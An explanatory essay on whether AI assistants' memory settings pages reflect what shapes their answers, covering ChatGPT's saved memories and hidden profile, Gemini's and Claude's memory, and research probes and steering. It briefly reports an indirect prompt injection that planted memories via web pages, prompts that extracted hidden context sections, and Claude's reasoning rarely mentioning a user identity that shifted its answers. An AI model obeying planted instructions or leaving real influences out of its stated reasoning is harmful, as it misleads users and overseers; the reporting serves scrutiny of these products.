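# Whether an AI assistant's memory page shows what actually shapes its answers

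## What an assistant shows its users, and what can shape its answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. At first, no information carried over from one conversation to the next. Companies have since added memory, so a user who mentions a nut allergy once need not mention it again next month. ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post by OpenAI. Users can open a settings page to read, correct or delete what the assistant remembers about them. The *displayed memory* is whatever this page shows, whether a list of entries or a written summary. It may not match what actually shapes the answers.

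Suppose a user named Ruth deletes the entry "is vegetarian" from this page because she eats meat again. The next evening she asks for dinner ideas and gets a lentil stew, a mushroom risotto and a chickpea curry.

Several things could explain this without any malfunction. The deleted entry may have been only one copy of the fact. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a saved entry does not remove mentions of the same information from past conversations, and a deletion can take time to go through. The assistant may still have access to an old request for a vegetarian Christmas menu. It may also have inferred the fact from other entries, if Ruth's page includes "gets a vegetable box every Thursday" and "likes tofu recipes". Ruth may have given the hint herself by mentioning the chickpeas in her cupboard a minute earlier. It could also be chance, since plenty of meat-eaters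 would get the same suggestions.

People who build these systems often use diet as an example. OpenAI uses "I'm vegetarian" to illustrate a personal preference, and checks whether ChatGPT suggests suitable dishes when a user with that preference asks for meal-prep ideas. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes asking once for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and says ChatGPT has remembered a dislike of lentils ever since.

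### The text an assistant answers from

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The weights do not change during ordinary use, so a chatbot does not learn from its users as they type, contrary to a common belief that Lin (2026) corrects in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. The text that the product passes to the model does change. This text, called the context, contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the product adds. The model uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, appends it to the context and repeats. Unless the software always picks the most likely option, the same context can produce different answers on different runs.

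Lin also sorts information by where it sits. Some is in the weights, as a lossy compression of the training text, and some is in the context. The rest is in external stores such as logs, user profiles and documents, from which the product copies selected parts into the context. What an assistant "remembers" about Ruth between conversations is of this external kind. (OpenAI may also train later models on chats from personal accounts, but a data setting separate from the memory controls governs that.)

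A sample prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tells the model to be a helpful personal assistant, gives instructions for using what it knows, and then pastes in the 20 stored memories most similar to the question. A memory that ranks twenty-first never reaches the model. The instructions also matter, because one version of the prompt warns against forcing unrelated memories into the answer, while another lets the model omit a memory only if it is completely unrelated. A user who reads a list of stored memories doesn't see the ranking or the instructions.

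A stored fact normally has to be added to the context as text before it can affect an answer, and a company can show that text to its users. An exception is training a model further on one user's data, which would leave no such text to show. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chat over time, mentions this alternative.

### Six routes from a user to an answer

The simplest case is *custom instructions*, a box where the user writes what the assistant should know and how it should respond. The user can read this text at any time, and it stays in force until they change it.

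*Saved memories* are separate short entries about a user, such as Ruth's "is vegetarian", that the user can read and delete. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT's memory, distinguishes entries that a user asks for from entries that the model saves without being asked. Both kinds are plain text and remain after the conversation ends. In ChatGPT, they remain even if the user deletes the chat they came from, because OpenAI stores them separately.

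A *background profile* is a text about the user that a model writes and updates from past chats without being asked. OpenAI calls its version of this process "Dreaming." In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described how ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of a user's earlier conversations and inserted it into the context of each new chat, and he shared a prompt that gives a good idea of what the summary contains. A company could therefore display such a profile in full, but the settings may instead show a shortened, readable version, the *memory summary*. The profile lasts from one conversation to the next, though the model keeps revising its wording.

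With *chat retrieval*, a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the product looks up passages from past conversations and gives them to the model when it answers. These passages are text too, and they remain available as long as the old chats do. The choice of passages depends on the question, so a settings page can't list them in advance without printing the whole history, but an assistant could show them beside each answer. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that the system "will only tell you what the updated memory is", and not which memory it used.

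*Connected files and mail* work in much the same way. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on files in the user's Library and on linked accounts such as Gmail. Other people wrote much of this text. A newsletter from a vegetarian cooking school could point to Ruth's old diet long after she has cleaned up her memory page. ChatGPT can use the newsletter until she deletes it or disconnects the account, and any information it has already drawn from the newsletter remains in those conversations.

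*In-conversation inference* is a guess about the user that the model makes from the current conversation. The product does not store it anywhere. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks for help with a short e-mail requesting sick leave. She has not mentioned her position, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet a model can plausibly infer all three. Anyone who wanted to display these conclusions would first have to extract them from the model. *Implicit personalization* occurs when cues in the conversation change the answers although the user has stated nothing. The guess ends with the conversation, but the chat remains, and a background profile may later include what the chat implied. If Ruth writes in the same way tomorrow, the model may well guess the same thing again.

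These six routes are the main ones, but there are others. ChatGPT can use remembered details to phrase a web search, so a user's diet can affect which restaurants the search returns before the model starts its answer. Products also pass on account details. In a 2026 study, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, puts the e-mail address of the user's account into the context. When they supplied the identities of prominent AI figures, Claude became slightly less confident in predictions about its own behaviour, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Its written reasoning referred to who the user was only 118 times in 14,066 trials, so someone reading that reasoning would have missed nearly all of this effect.

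### Looking inside the model and testing from outside

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word. The model's weights are the same for every user, but its activations depend on the text it is processing, so a guess about Ruth must be somewhere in the activations. The *user model* is the model's internal representation of the person it is talking to.

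To test whether the activations contain information about, say, a user's diet, researchers collect many conversations in which the diet is known, record the activations and fit a *linear probe*. This simple classifier multiplies each number by a coefficient and predicts one attribute from the total. If the probe does well on conversations it has not seen, the activations contain information about diet. How much this proves is disputed. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A classifier that used counts of words and letter sequences, without a language model, did about as well. It matched the probe's 98% accuracy for age and reached 92% for gender, against the probe's 94%. The conversations came from language models playing users of a given type, so the wording contained clues by design. Garg concludes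 that the scores cannot establish that a user model exists, but does not conclude that there is none.

Probes also generalize poorly. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that contained planted cues about the user. With Llama-3.1, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on what the model inferred from natural conversations. An attribute can also be readable in the activations without influencing what the model writes, a possibility central to *Representation Without Control* (2026).

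*Steering* tests influence directly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method. Researchers take pairs of texts that differ in one respect, average the activations for each side, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they add at a chosen strength while the model answers. They can also remove a direction and see whether the behaviour goes away.

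Holmov and colleagues did this for beliefs about users. They compressed the activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that a second copy of the model could use them alone to reproduce the first copy's answers to questions about the user. Shifting the 128 numbers towards another value, for instance from male to female, flipped 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice answers about the user. Steering the uncompressed activations flipped 21%, and a random shift flipped 13%. In one example, a lower inferred income moved the model's travel recommendations towards cheaper options. The method is imprecise, however, and also flipped 37% of answers about attributes the researchers had not targeted.

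Probes and steering need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their commercial assistants. A *counterfactual test* needs only questions and answers, because the tester asks the same question with and without one piece of information about the user and compares the answers. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, built 50 matched pairs of conversations for each of nine kinds of user. Both conversations in a pair covered the same topics and ended with the same request for five films, but only one contained cues such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration.

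Because answers vary from run to run, a single comparison is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues made the model choose its most likely word at every step and relied on the 50 pairs to average out chance differences. Ruth cannot control a commercial assistant's word choice this way, but she could ask for dinner ideas thirty times before the deletion and thirty times after, each time in a fresh chat, and compare the number of meatless dishes.

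### What a faithful profile is faithful to

People can mean different things when they call a profile accurate. They may mean that it is *true of the user*, in which case "is vegetarian" is inaccurate because Ruth eats meat. Many users care about this kind of accuracy. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences from their own histories, the participants were mostly curious, but misrepresentation was one of the two main sources of discomfort. People may instead mean that a profile is *true to the conversations*, so that something the user wrote supports every line. "Is vegetarian" may be accurate in this sense if Ruth once said she was. The Axios reporter's lentils entry is more doubtful, since one meal plan is weak evidence of a lasting dislike.

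Lastly, a profile can be *true to what drives the answers*. If Ruth's assistant still steers her towards chickpeas, then "probably vegetarian" is accurate about her assistant, however wrong it is about her. Holmov and colleagues likewise treat the user model as the model's belief about who the user is, which no fact about the real person can confirm or refute. The question of whether a memory page shows what shapes the answers concerns only this last sense, which is what "faithful" means from here on.

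A faithful profile needs three properties. It is *complete* if it shows everything about the user that changes answers, *effective* if what it shows does change answers, and *editable* if, after a correction, the assistant answers as if the corrected information had been true from the start. These are working definitions for comparing products and experiments, not an industry standard.

Completeness has a simple formal version. Let q be the request, d the displayed text, and s everything else the system holds about the user, including what the model has picked up from the conversation. The display is complete if, for every request,

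P(answer | q, d, s) = P(answer | q, d).

Given the displayed text and the request, the rest doesn't change the probability of any answer. This resembles what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. To estimate a coin's bias from a hundred tosses, you only need the number of heads, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. Likewise, two users whose pages read the same and who ask for the same thing should have the same chance of getting the risotto.

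q has to stand for what the user wants, not the user's exact words. Otherwise, any guess the model made from those words would count as part of the request, and the definition would automatically exempt it. The manner of asking belongs in s, along with the earlier turns of the conversation. The definition also doesn't limit length, so a page that printed every stored chat and file would be largely complete even though nobody would read it.

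A memory page can be complete without every entry being effective. It might list everything that matters, along with entries that never rank high enough to reach the model. An effective entry need not affect every answer. For example, "Is vegetarian" should change dinner suggestions but not an answer about tax returns.

Editability is the strictest requirement. After Ruth corrects the entry listing her as vegetarian, the assistant's answers to her should follow the same distribution as its answers to an otherwise identical user who has always eaten meat and whose chats and files reflect that. An entry can be effective without being editable if deleting it changes some answers but old chats and neighbouring entries keep others the same. Deletion is also ambiguous. Ruth may mean that she is no longer vegetarian, or only that she wants to keep her diet private, in which case the right comparison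 is with a user whose diet the assistant has never learned anything about.

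## ChatGPT: from a list of saved memories to a partial summary

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users in February 2024. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which announced the test, gives the example of a parent who mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later asks for help with a birthday card. ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI has since rebuilt the system twice, and each version has given users a different view of the text the model receives about them.

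### 2024: a list of entries

ChatGPT saved an entry when the user asked it to, or when it picked up a detail by itself. All entries went into a list in the settings, where the user could delete them one at a time or all at once. In September 2024 OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice that led to the list and appeared in the conversation when ChatGPT saved something. The company also said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive facts, such as health details, unless the user asked.

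The list of saved memories on ChatGPT's settings page was close to what the model received. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, got ChatGPT to print parts of its context in spring 2025. His post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* describes a section headed "Model Set Context", which held the saved memories as dated lines, for example that the user lives in Seattle.

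Rehberger had already shown that an attacker could make ChatGPT save a memory without the user's consent by planting instructions in text it reads, such as a web page. This attack, known as indirect prompt injection, still worked in 2025, though the user would find the planted entry in the list.

Looking back in its 2026 post on Dreaming, OpenAI found the list wanting for other reasons. ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation, and it relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It tended to lose whatever the user mentioned in passing. Entries also went out of date, because nothing revised them once the trip was over. (Whether the conversations supported the entries in the first place is another matter, which *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined for 2,050 of them.)

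Long lists also filled up. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT began to rank saved memories by factors such as how recent a detail is and how often the user talks about the topic. It kept the highest-ranking entries "top of mind" and moved others to the background. Plus and Pro subscribers could see which entries were at the top, move entries up or down, and restore earlier versions of the list. Background entries are presumably less likely to change an answer, so the page helped users see which memories were more likely to matter, which few memory controls do.

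### 2025: a profile that the settings did not show

The bigger change had come six months before, on 10 April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. Paying subscribers got this first, and a lighter version reached free users in June. OpenAI described the addition as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats to improve future ones". It said the aim was to make answers more relevant and personal, and to make ChatGPT more useful the more a person used it. Axios reports an example from Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI. A nurse suggested four vaccinations to her, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results she had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed it was a good idea.

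Users could switch the feature off, ask ChatGPT what it remembered, or tell it in conversation to change something. They could open and read their saved memories, but not the insights.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes how he first noticed the effect. He uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. The resulting picture showed the costume and a large sign in the background that read "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. This explanation is plausible, since he is based there and his request had not mentioned the town, though a model's explanation of its own output is weak evidence.

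The profile reached the model as text, so the model could copy it out. Willison used a prompt another user had shared, which asked for everything under four named headings, word for word. Rehberger first asked for an outline of the context with the number of items under each heading, then for one section at a time. Between them they found six sections about the user.

| Section heading | What it held | Example |
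|---|---|---|
| Model Set Context | The saved memories, with dates | The user likes ice cream and cookies |
| Assistant Response Preferences | How the user supposedly likes to get answers; 15 entries in Rehberger's main account | Prefers structured formats such as XML or JSON |
| Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights | Paragraphs on subjects that kept coming up; 8 in Rehberger's main account, none in a test account | Recurring interest in the carbon footprint of AI, aviation and orchestras |
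| Helpful User Insights | Facts and traits; 14 in Rehberger's main account | Is an avid birdwatcher |
| Recent Conversation Content | About 40 recent chats, with a time, a title of a few words and every message the user typed, but no replies | Questions about the weather in Seattle, then Portland |
| User Interaction Metadata | Statistics on usage and device; usually 17 in the web version | Age of the account, local hour, screen size, dark mode |

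Only the saved memories appeared in the settings. Users could neither read nor edit the other five sections there.

Some of the hidden entries repeated what the user had said, such as a name or a city. Others inferred personality traits from behaviour. After Willison asked ChatGPT to play a highly dramatic pelican and a walrus with a Russian accent, his profile described a user who sometimes takes a theatrical approach but "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone". It also generalised from his requests for recalculations that he cross-checks information. Rehberger's profile treated his tests of AI security as evidence of "an analytical and structured problem-solving approach". Most such entries in his account had a confidence label, but every label he saw was "high", so the labels did not help distinguish stated facts from guesses.

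The metadata rated 30 of Willison's last 121 messages as "good interaction quality" and 9 as bad, with no explanation of how these ratings were made. It also listed him as active on 8 of the last 7 days, which is impossible.

Rehberger warned that ChatGPT might have invented some of the text it printed about its own context. His outline listed three "memory-wipe events", which do not exist, and ChatGPT sometimes copied entries from other sections into the saved memories. But he got consistent results from two accounts. His output and Willison's also share details that neither man's prompt contained, including the same caution that the user's location may be wrong because of a VPN (a service that disguises it) and the same internal model label, gpt4t_1_v4_mm_0116. A model is unlikely to invent the same label twice. The matching headings are weaker evidence, because Willison's prompt supplied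 them. The sections were therefore very probably real, although ChatGPT could have misquoted any single entry.

Both men had expected ChatGPT to search old chats when it answered, but it apparently could not do so then. Rehberger asked three times about specific one-off conversations from about a year earlier, and ChatGPT had no information about them. At that point, an old vegetarian Christmas menu like Ruth's could have affected a new answer only if the profile had kept some trace of it. But in January 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT more reliable at finding specific details in past chats for Plus and Pro subscribers.

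Willison objected to losing control over the context, not to errors in the profile. He had worried that one silly conversation would colour everything, but he conceded that the model was good at choosing what to keep. He thinks getting good results from a language model depends on deciding what goes into its context. He could browse and prune the old notes, but now his fondness for dogs in pelican costumes could enter a chat about serious work. The change also spoiled his experiments. While testing whether OpenAI's model o3 could guess the location of a photo, he realized that it could get his town from earlier chats, and he had to start again.

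Rehberger found that he could turn off the feature altogether or archive the conversations he did not want ChatGPT to draw on. Neither option let him read the profile. Users could still tell ChatGPT that a detail was wrong, but they had no direct way to check whether the correction had taken effect. He wanted users to be able to inspect the profile at any time and, at a minimum, delete entries. He also noted that two people can get different answers to the same prompt because their histories differ, which makes reports of strange behaviour hard to reproduce.

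Willison asked for memory that stays inside one project, a folder of related chats and files. OpenAI added this in August 2025. With project-only memory, chats in a project do not use memories from outside it, and nothing from the project carries over to other chats. This does not show the user any more of the profile, but it reduces the unseen material that could affect an answer.

### 2026: Dreaming and the memory summary

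On 4 June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a more capable version of Dreaming. The company now describes the 2025 profile as the first version.

OpenAI says Dreaming condenses many of a user's conversations, including details mentioned in passing, into a store of memories that it revises over time. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT can go back to recommending places near the user's home. OpenAI acknowledges that the 2025 version was never good enough to work without saved memories. The company has since cut the computing power needed to serve Dreaming to free users to about a fifth, and doubled the memory capacity of Plus and Pro subscribers.

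The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the memory summary as a page with categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education, where the user can select "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again". OpenAI suggests asking the model for more detail on a subject.

Users can now read and correct a version of their background profile, which they could not do in 2025. But the text they read is no longer the text the model works from, as it was with the 2024 list. OpenAI's post does not explain how the system shortens the memories into the summary, or how a correction to the summary reaches the memories.

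### What OpenAI's recall tests measure

OpenAI tested three abilities in each of three generations of the system: saved memories alone, saved memories with the first version of Dreaming, and the 2026 version of Dreaming.

One is carrying context forward. In OpenAI's example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist covering several brands. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger based on the photographer's own camera, housing and flashes. The test consists of questions like this, which require a fact about the user, and answers score higher when they use that fact correctly.

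OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of preferences: instructions ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints such as a vegetarian diet, and preferences that follow from circumstances, such as local options for someone who lives near San Francisco. It tests whether memory stays current with questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. In its example, a user who is back home asks for take-out that is still open, and ChatGPT relies on an outdated memory and lists all-night restaurants in Singapore.

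SuanNi's *ChatGPT’s New Dreaming Memory Boosts Factual Accuracy to 83%* gives the 2026 scores as 82.8% for carrying context forward, 71.3% for preferences and 75.1% for staying current. ChatGPT therefore fell short on carrying context forward about one time in six, either because Dreaming had not kept the fact or because the model did not use it properly.

These tests measure usefulness by comparing an answer with something the testers know about the user. None compares the summary page with what ChatGPT uses, so a detail that improves an answer counts fully even if the summary omits it. OpenAI's own example of a trip to Singapore includes a detail that a short summary could easily omit. For the first night, ChatGPT recommends restaurants that take reservations over the city's food halls because "you dislike cramped solo seating". The user learns of this memory only because the model happens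 to mention it. Better scores could even widen the gap between the summary and what ChatGPT uses, since a short summary could omit more if the system remembers and applies more small details.

The instruction about Stan comes closest to testing editability, because the user has asked for a change and the testers can check whether ChatGPT complies. But ChatGPT could pass the test by never naming Stan, even if it still took him into account when planning parties.

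### What each control does

OpenAI is more explicit about the limits of the memory summary on its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, than in its launch post. As of late October 2026, OpenAI states on the page that the summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. The summary may omit details that are less relevant, details that are "unsuitable for the summary", and details from sources that it does not display individually.

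Each of these exceptions makes the summary less complete. A detail of little general relevance can still determine one answer, as Ruth's chickpeas might. OpenAI does not define "unsuitable". If the term covers sensitive subjects such as health, the summary leaves out some of the inferences users would most want to check. The exception for undisplayed sources could cover something ChatGPT learned from an e-mail.

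Users can also correct the summary, either by typing into a text field or by highlighting a passage. But correcting the summary does not change the old chats, which ChatGPT can still look up.

*Sources* is a list that may appear below an individual answer. In January 2026, ChatGPT began to show which past chats it had used to answer questions about them. In May, OpenAI extended the list to saved memories and custom instructions, and for some subscribers to files and Gmail messages. The list is more informative than the summary about what shaped a given answer. It helps with completeness because it can include an old email that the summary never mentions, and with effectiveness because it shows an item in use. From the list, users can also correct or delete a saved memory, delete a chat, or mark an item as not relevant.

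But OpenAI warned when it introduced the list, and still warns on the help page, that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response. So Ruth cannot take a missing list as proof that nothing personal went into her dinner ideas. If the model guessed her diet from how she phrased the request, there would be no document to list.

*Don't mention this again* is a weak form of editability because it reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the source in place. OpenAI describes it in one place as reducing references and in another as a way to ask ChatGPT not to use the information. These are different, because ChatGPT might stop writing "since you're vegetarian" but keep suggesting lentils. Ruth would then lose her only sign that her old diet still affected the answers.

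*Deleting* information serves editability better, but the user has to delete it everywhere it is stored. OpenAI lists the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library and connected apps. Anyone who used Willison's 2025 method of archiving conversations to keep them out of later answers would therefore have to delete those chats too to remove the information.

The option *Delete and turn off memory* removes the remembered information shown in the summary. OpenAI does not say whether it also removes the details that the summary omits. The chats stay, and if the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may build new memories from them, including details the user had deleted.

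OpenAI introduced *locked chats* in October 2026. They disappear from the ordinary chat history, and new messages in them do not personalize other chats. But locking a chat does not remove what ChatGPT had already remembered from it. If a user locks a chat about an illness, those memories may still affect a later answer, and the chat that most obviously explains it will be missing from the ordinary history.

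Turning memory off stops personalization, but it does not disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations". The same exception applies to temporary chats, which otherwise leave no memories behind. Some such exception is reasonable, since a person who has described a plan to hurt someone should not be able to erase the warning by turning memory off. But the help page does not specify which information OpenAI uses in this way, so even with memory off, users cannot be sure that ChatGPT uses nothing from their earlier chats.

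Ruth could roughly test effectiveness by making the same request in a regular chat and in an unpersonalized *temporary chat*. Since August 2026, users can choose at the start whether a temporary chat draws on memories, custom instructions and plugins, and by default it uses none of them. Because this switches off everything at once, she could not tell which memory made the difference. The test also would not reveal the effect of any cue in her wording, which is the same in both chats.

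Some inferences about the user are not part of memory and do not appear in the memory summary. In January 2026 OpenAI began to predict whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the hours the person is active and usage patterns over time. The prediction determines which safeguards apply, so a wrong one can change what an adult gets from ChatGPT. OpenAI is in some ways more open about this prediction than about the background profile. Users can check in their account settings whether ChatGPT has added the safeguards, and an adult can correct a wrong prediction with a selfie.

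### Why OpenAI chose a summary, and who wanted the list back

OpenAI's main argument against the list is that users had to maintain it. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes the company's example of two entries, one about training for a marathon and one about a sprained ankle. Both can be true, but the list does not connect them, and a model that reads only the first may suggest a long run. A text that ChatGPT rewrites from time to time can record that the training has stopped because of the ankle. OpenAI also cites the scale of the task, which is to keep memory useful for hundreds of millions of people over several years.

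These are good reasons to let a model keep the profile up to date, but weaker reasons to show users only a shortened version. OpenAI could rewrite the profile every night and still display all of it, much as Willison and Rehberger saw theirs in 2025. People may read a summary, but most would not get through a full profile in the 2025 format, with every message from 40 chats. A page could show the summary first and let users open the complete text.

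Some users thought the change was a step back. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune argued that an automatic summary cannot preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities as reliably as entries that the user chose to store. Others in the thread had used saved memories as working rules, for example that ChatGPT should patch a draft instead of rewriting it. One of them wrote that with separate entries, they could usually find and fix the one causing a problem. Another, who compared saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard, feared that detailed notes on supplements, medication and follow-up dates would shrink to a line about insomnia and sleep medication.

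A short line on the dashboard does not prove that the database has lost the details, because Dreaming may keep more than the summary shows. Several users reported that ChatGPT now forgot instructions or drifted into flattery, but they had not run controlled comparisons. From the summary alone, they could not tell whether ChatGPT had lost a memory or just didn't display it.

It is not entirely clear whether OpenAI means the summary to replace saved memories. A forum staff member told Deltarune that the summary "is not intended to replace Saved Memories", and later passed the complaints on. Yet OpenAI's release notes and help page describe the list as the "legacy" system and an alternative to the new one, and one user in the thread asked whether that meant OpenAI would eventually remove it. Someone replying to chiemi_baba in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* still recommended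 saved memories as the safer place for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

Users who have the option can switch back by selecting "Saved memories" under Settings, Personalization, Memory. To return to how memory worked in 2024, they also have to turn off the separate setting "Reference chat history" if it is on, because it lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. OpenAI then schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Ruth would have a list that she can read line by line, but she would have to remember to update it when she starts eating meat again.

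## Gemini and Claude: how two other assistants show what they remember

Gemini, Google's assistant, drew on its users' old conversations for 21 months before they got a page showing what it had learned from those conversations. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, at first kept no profile of its users, and they could see when it searched their old chats. Both companies later added a written summary much like ChatGPT's.

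### Gemini before the summary

Gemini began recalling past chats for paying subscribers in February 2025. Its answers "may indicate" when it has used an earlier conversation, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Advanced can now recall and use your past chats* (2025). The feature reached free users a year later. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) explains that they could ask "Did you use any info from past chats" after an answer. The reply, like ChatGPT's explanation of the Half Moon Bay sign, is only the model's own account.

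Users had a better view of the information they gave Gemini on purpose. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a settings page where they could enter lines such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and later edit or delete them. Anything they asked Gemini to remember during a chat was saved there too. When Gemini used these entries, the label "Your saved info" usually appeared among the sources at the bottom of the answer, though Google warned that the label was occasionally wrong.

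In late October 2026, Oberoi (2026) wrote in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* that asking Gemini was the easiest way to check what a user had told it to remember. But Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found that asking gives inconsistent answers and doesn't always reveal everything. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* mentions complaints on Google's developer forum from users who couldn't edit or delete individual memories.

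Meanwhile Gemini gained a feature called Personal Intelligence, which lets it use a subscriber's Gmail, Calendar, Drive, photos, searches and YouTube history if the user connects them. In March 2026 Google told users that to remove something Gemini had remembered from a connected app, they had to delete every chat that contained the information and also disconnect the app. Google explained that Gemini might still use the information from an old chat if the user only disconnected the app, and might find it in the app again if the user only deleted the chats.

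To take both steps, Ruth would have to find every conversation that touched on her diet, then disconnect Google Workspace because of one cooking school newsletter. Disconnecting it would also cut Gemini off from her calendar. She could delete the newsletter instead, but Google warned that such a change might take days to affect Gemini.

The same help page excluded Live chats, Gemini's spoken conversations, from this kind of personalization. By June, a few months later, Live could also use memories of past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026).

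### Gemini's memory summary

Google began rolling out the memory summary around 10 November 2026. According to Google's support page, as reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026), users must be adults in the United States with a paid Google AI plan, use Gemini in English, and have both Memory and Keep Activity (which saves chats to the account) switched on. But Keverenge and Ellis each found the page working on a free account outside the US.

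The page sorts what Gemini remembers into categories that vary by user. HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「メモリーの要約」が追加。記憶している情報を確認、編集、削除可能に* describes a Japanese reviewer's page, which had one heading for his name, date of birth and address, and others for his car and his desk setup. Users can edit the text directly or type a request into a box. If the request is ambiguous, Gemini may ask what they mean.

A "memory history" shows when Gemini added or changed each item. In 2025, ChatGPT offered earlier versions of its list, but dates on single items are more useful for tracing a mistake. If "enjoys plant-based cooking" appeared on 3 October, Ruth can look through her chats from around that day to find out why.

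Whether the page shows everything is less certain. Ellis writes that it lets users check "exactly what Gemini knows" in one window, while Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, calls it a "snapshot view". These are journalists' descriptions, and Keverenge, who cites Google's support page on eligibility, reports no promise from Google that the summary is complete. OpenAI, by contrast, states on its help page that ChatGPT's summary leaves things out.

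Gemini's summary seems to leave things out too. Ellis describes Gemini generating it when the user opens the page, which suggests that the text is produced from data stored elsewhere. Gemini can also look things up in connected apps while it answers. Google gives the example "What did I search for last month?", and a summary short enough to read could not list a month of searches. Google has also been working on a separate page, "Remembered items", for text and images that users explicitly asked Gemini to keep. Oberoi found the page, not yet working, in the Google app's code, and features found this way sometimes never launch. If this one does, users may have two pages to check.

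Ellis also tested deletion. She had asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that she has two cats, and the fact appeared in the summary in English, the only language the summary supports. She typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats" into the box. Afterwards Gemini could not tell her how many cats she had, but it remembered that she had changed something about cats in her summary.

This is a better result than a change to the page alone. If the Afrikaans conversation was still in her history, Gemini either did not search it or did not use what it found. But a direct question is the easiest test to pass. Asking how much cat food to buy for a fortnight would reveal more, because the amount could fit two cats without Gemini ever mentioning them. What Gemini still remembered also matters, because a model can infer from the removal of a detail about cats that she has, or had, at least one. The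 request to delete the fact contains the fact, so it matters whether Google keeps the wording of such requests and whether the model ever receives it.

### Claude: a search the user can watch

Willison described Claude's first memory system in September 2025, drawing on the work of Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers AI products. Khemani found that Claude began every conversation with no memory of earlier ones and no profile of the user. It consulted past chats only when the user asked, and it searched the conversations themselves instead of a summary.

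Claude did this with *tools*, functions that a model can ask the surrounding software to run. The software adds the result to the context, and the model continues its answer from there. Claude had two tools for memory. The conversation_search tool looked for past chats relevant to a query, and recent_chats fetched chats by date and could restrict the results to one project. Willison confirmed this by asking Claude to list its tools with their original names and descriptions.

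Claude's interface shows these requests, known as *tool calls*, as they happen. Ruth can see Claude search her old chats when she asks for the menu she and Claude planned in December. If she asks for dinner ideas and no search appears, her old chats didn't affect that answer, at least under this design, and she can look for the cause in her own wording.

ChatGPT's profile gave no such signal, because it was in the context of every conversation. Willison wants to know what goes into the context, so he preferred Claude's approach. Claude also kept no hidden description of his personality that a model had derived from what he typed. A search could return his own messages, such as those about a pelican.

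A visible search shows that Claude looked at an old chat, but not that the chat changed the answer. The passages a search adds normally stay in the context, so Claude can still rely on them several answers later without searching again. A record of chat searches also doesn't cover anything else the product puts into the context, such as the account e-mail address that Zhong and colleagues found in Claude Code.

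The design also makes memory less useful to people who don't know what to ask for. In OpenAI's vaccination example, an assistant that waits for an explicit request would have used the lab results only if the nurse had thought to ask for them.

### Claude's written memory

On 11 September 2025, the day before Willison's post, Anthropic announced a second kind of memory for its Team and Enterprise customers. With a setting called "Generate memory of chat history", Claude gradually learns about a user's work, such as processes, client needs and priorities. Each project has a separate memory, so client work does not mix with plans for a product launch.

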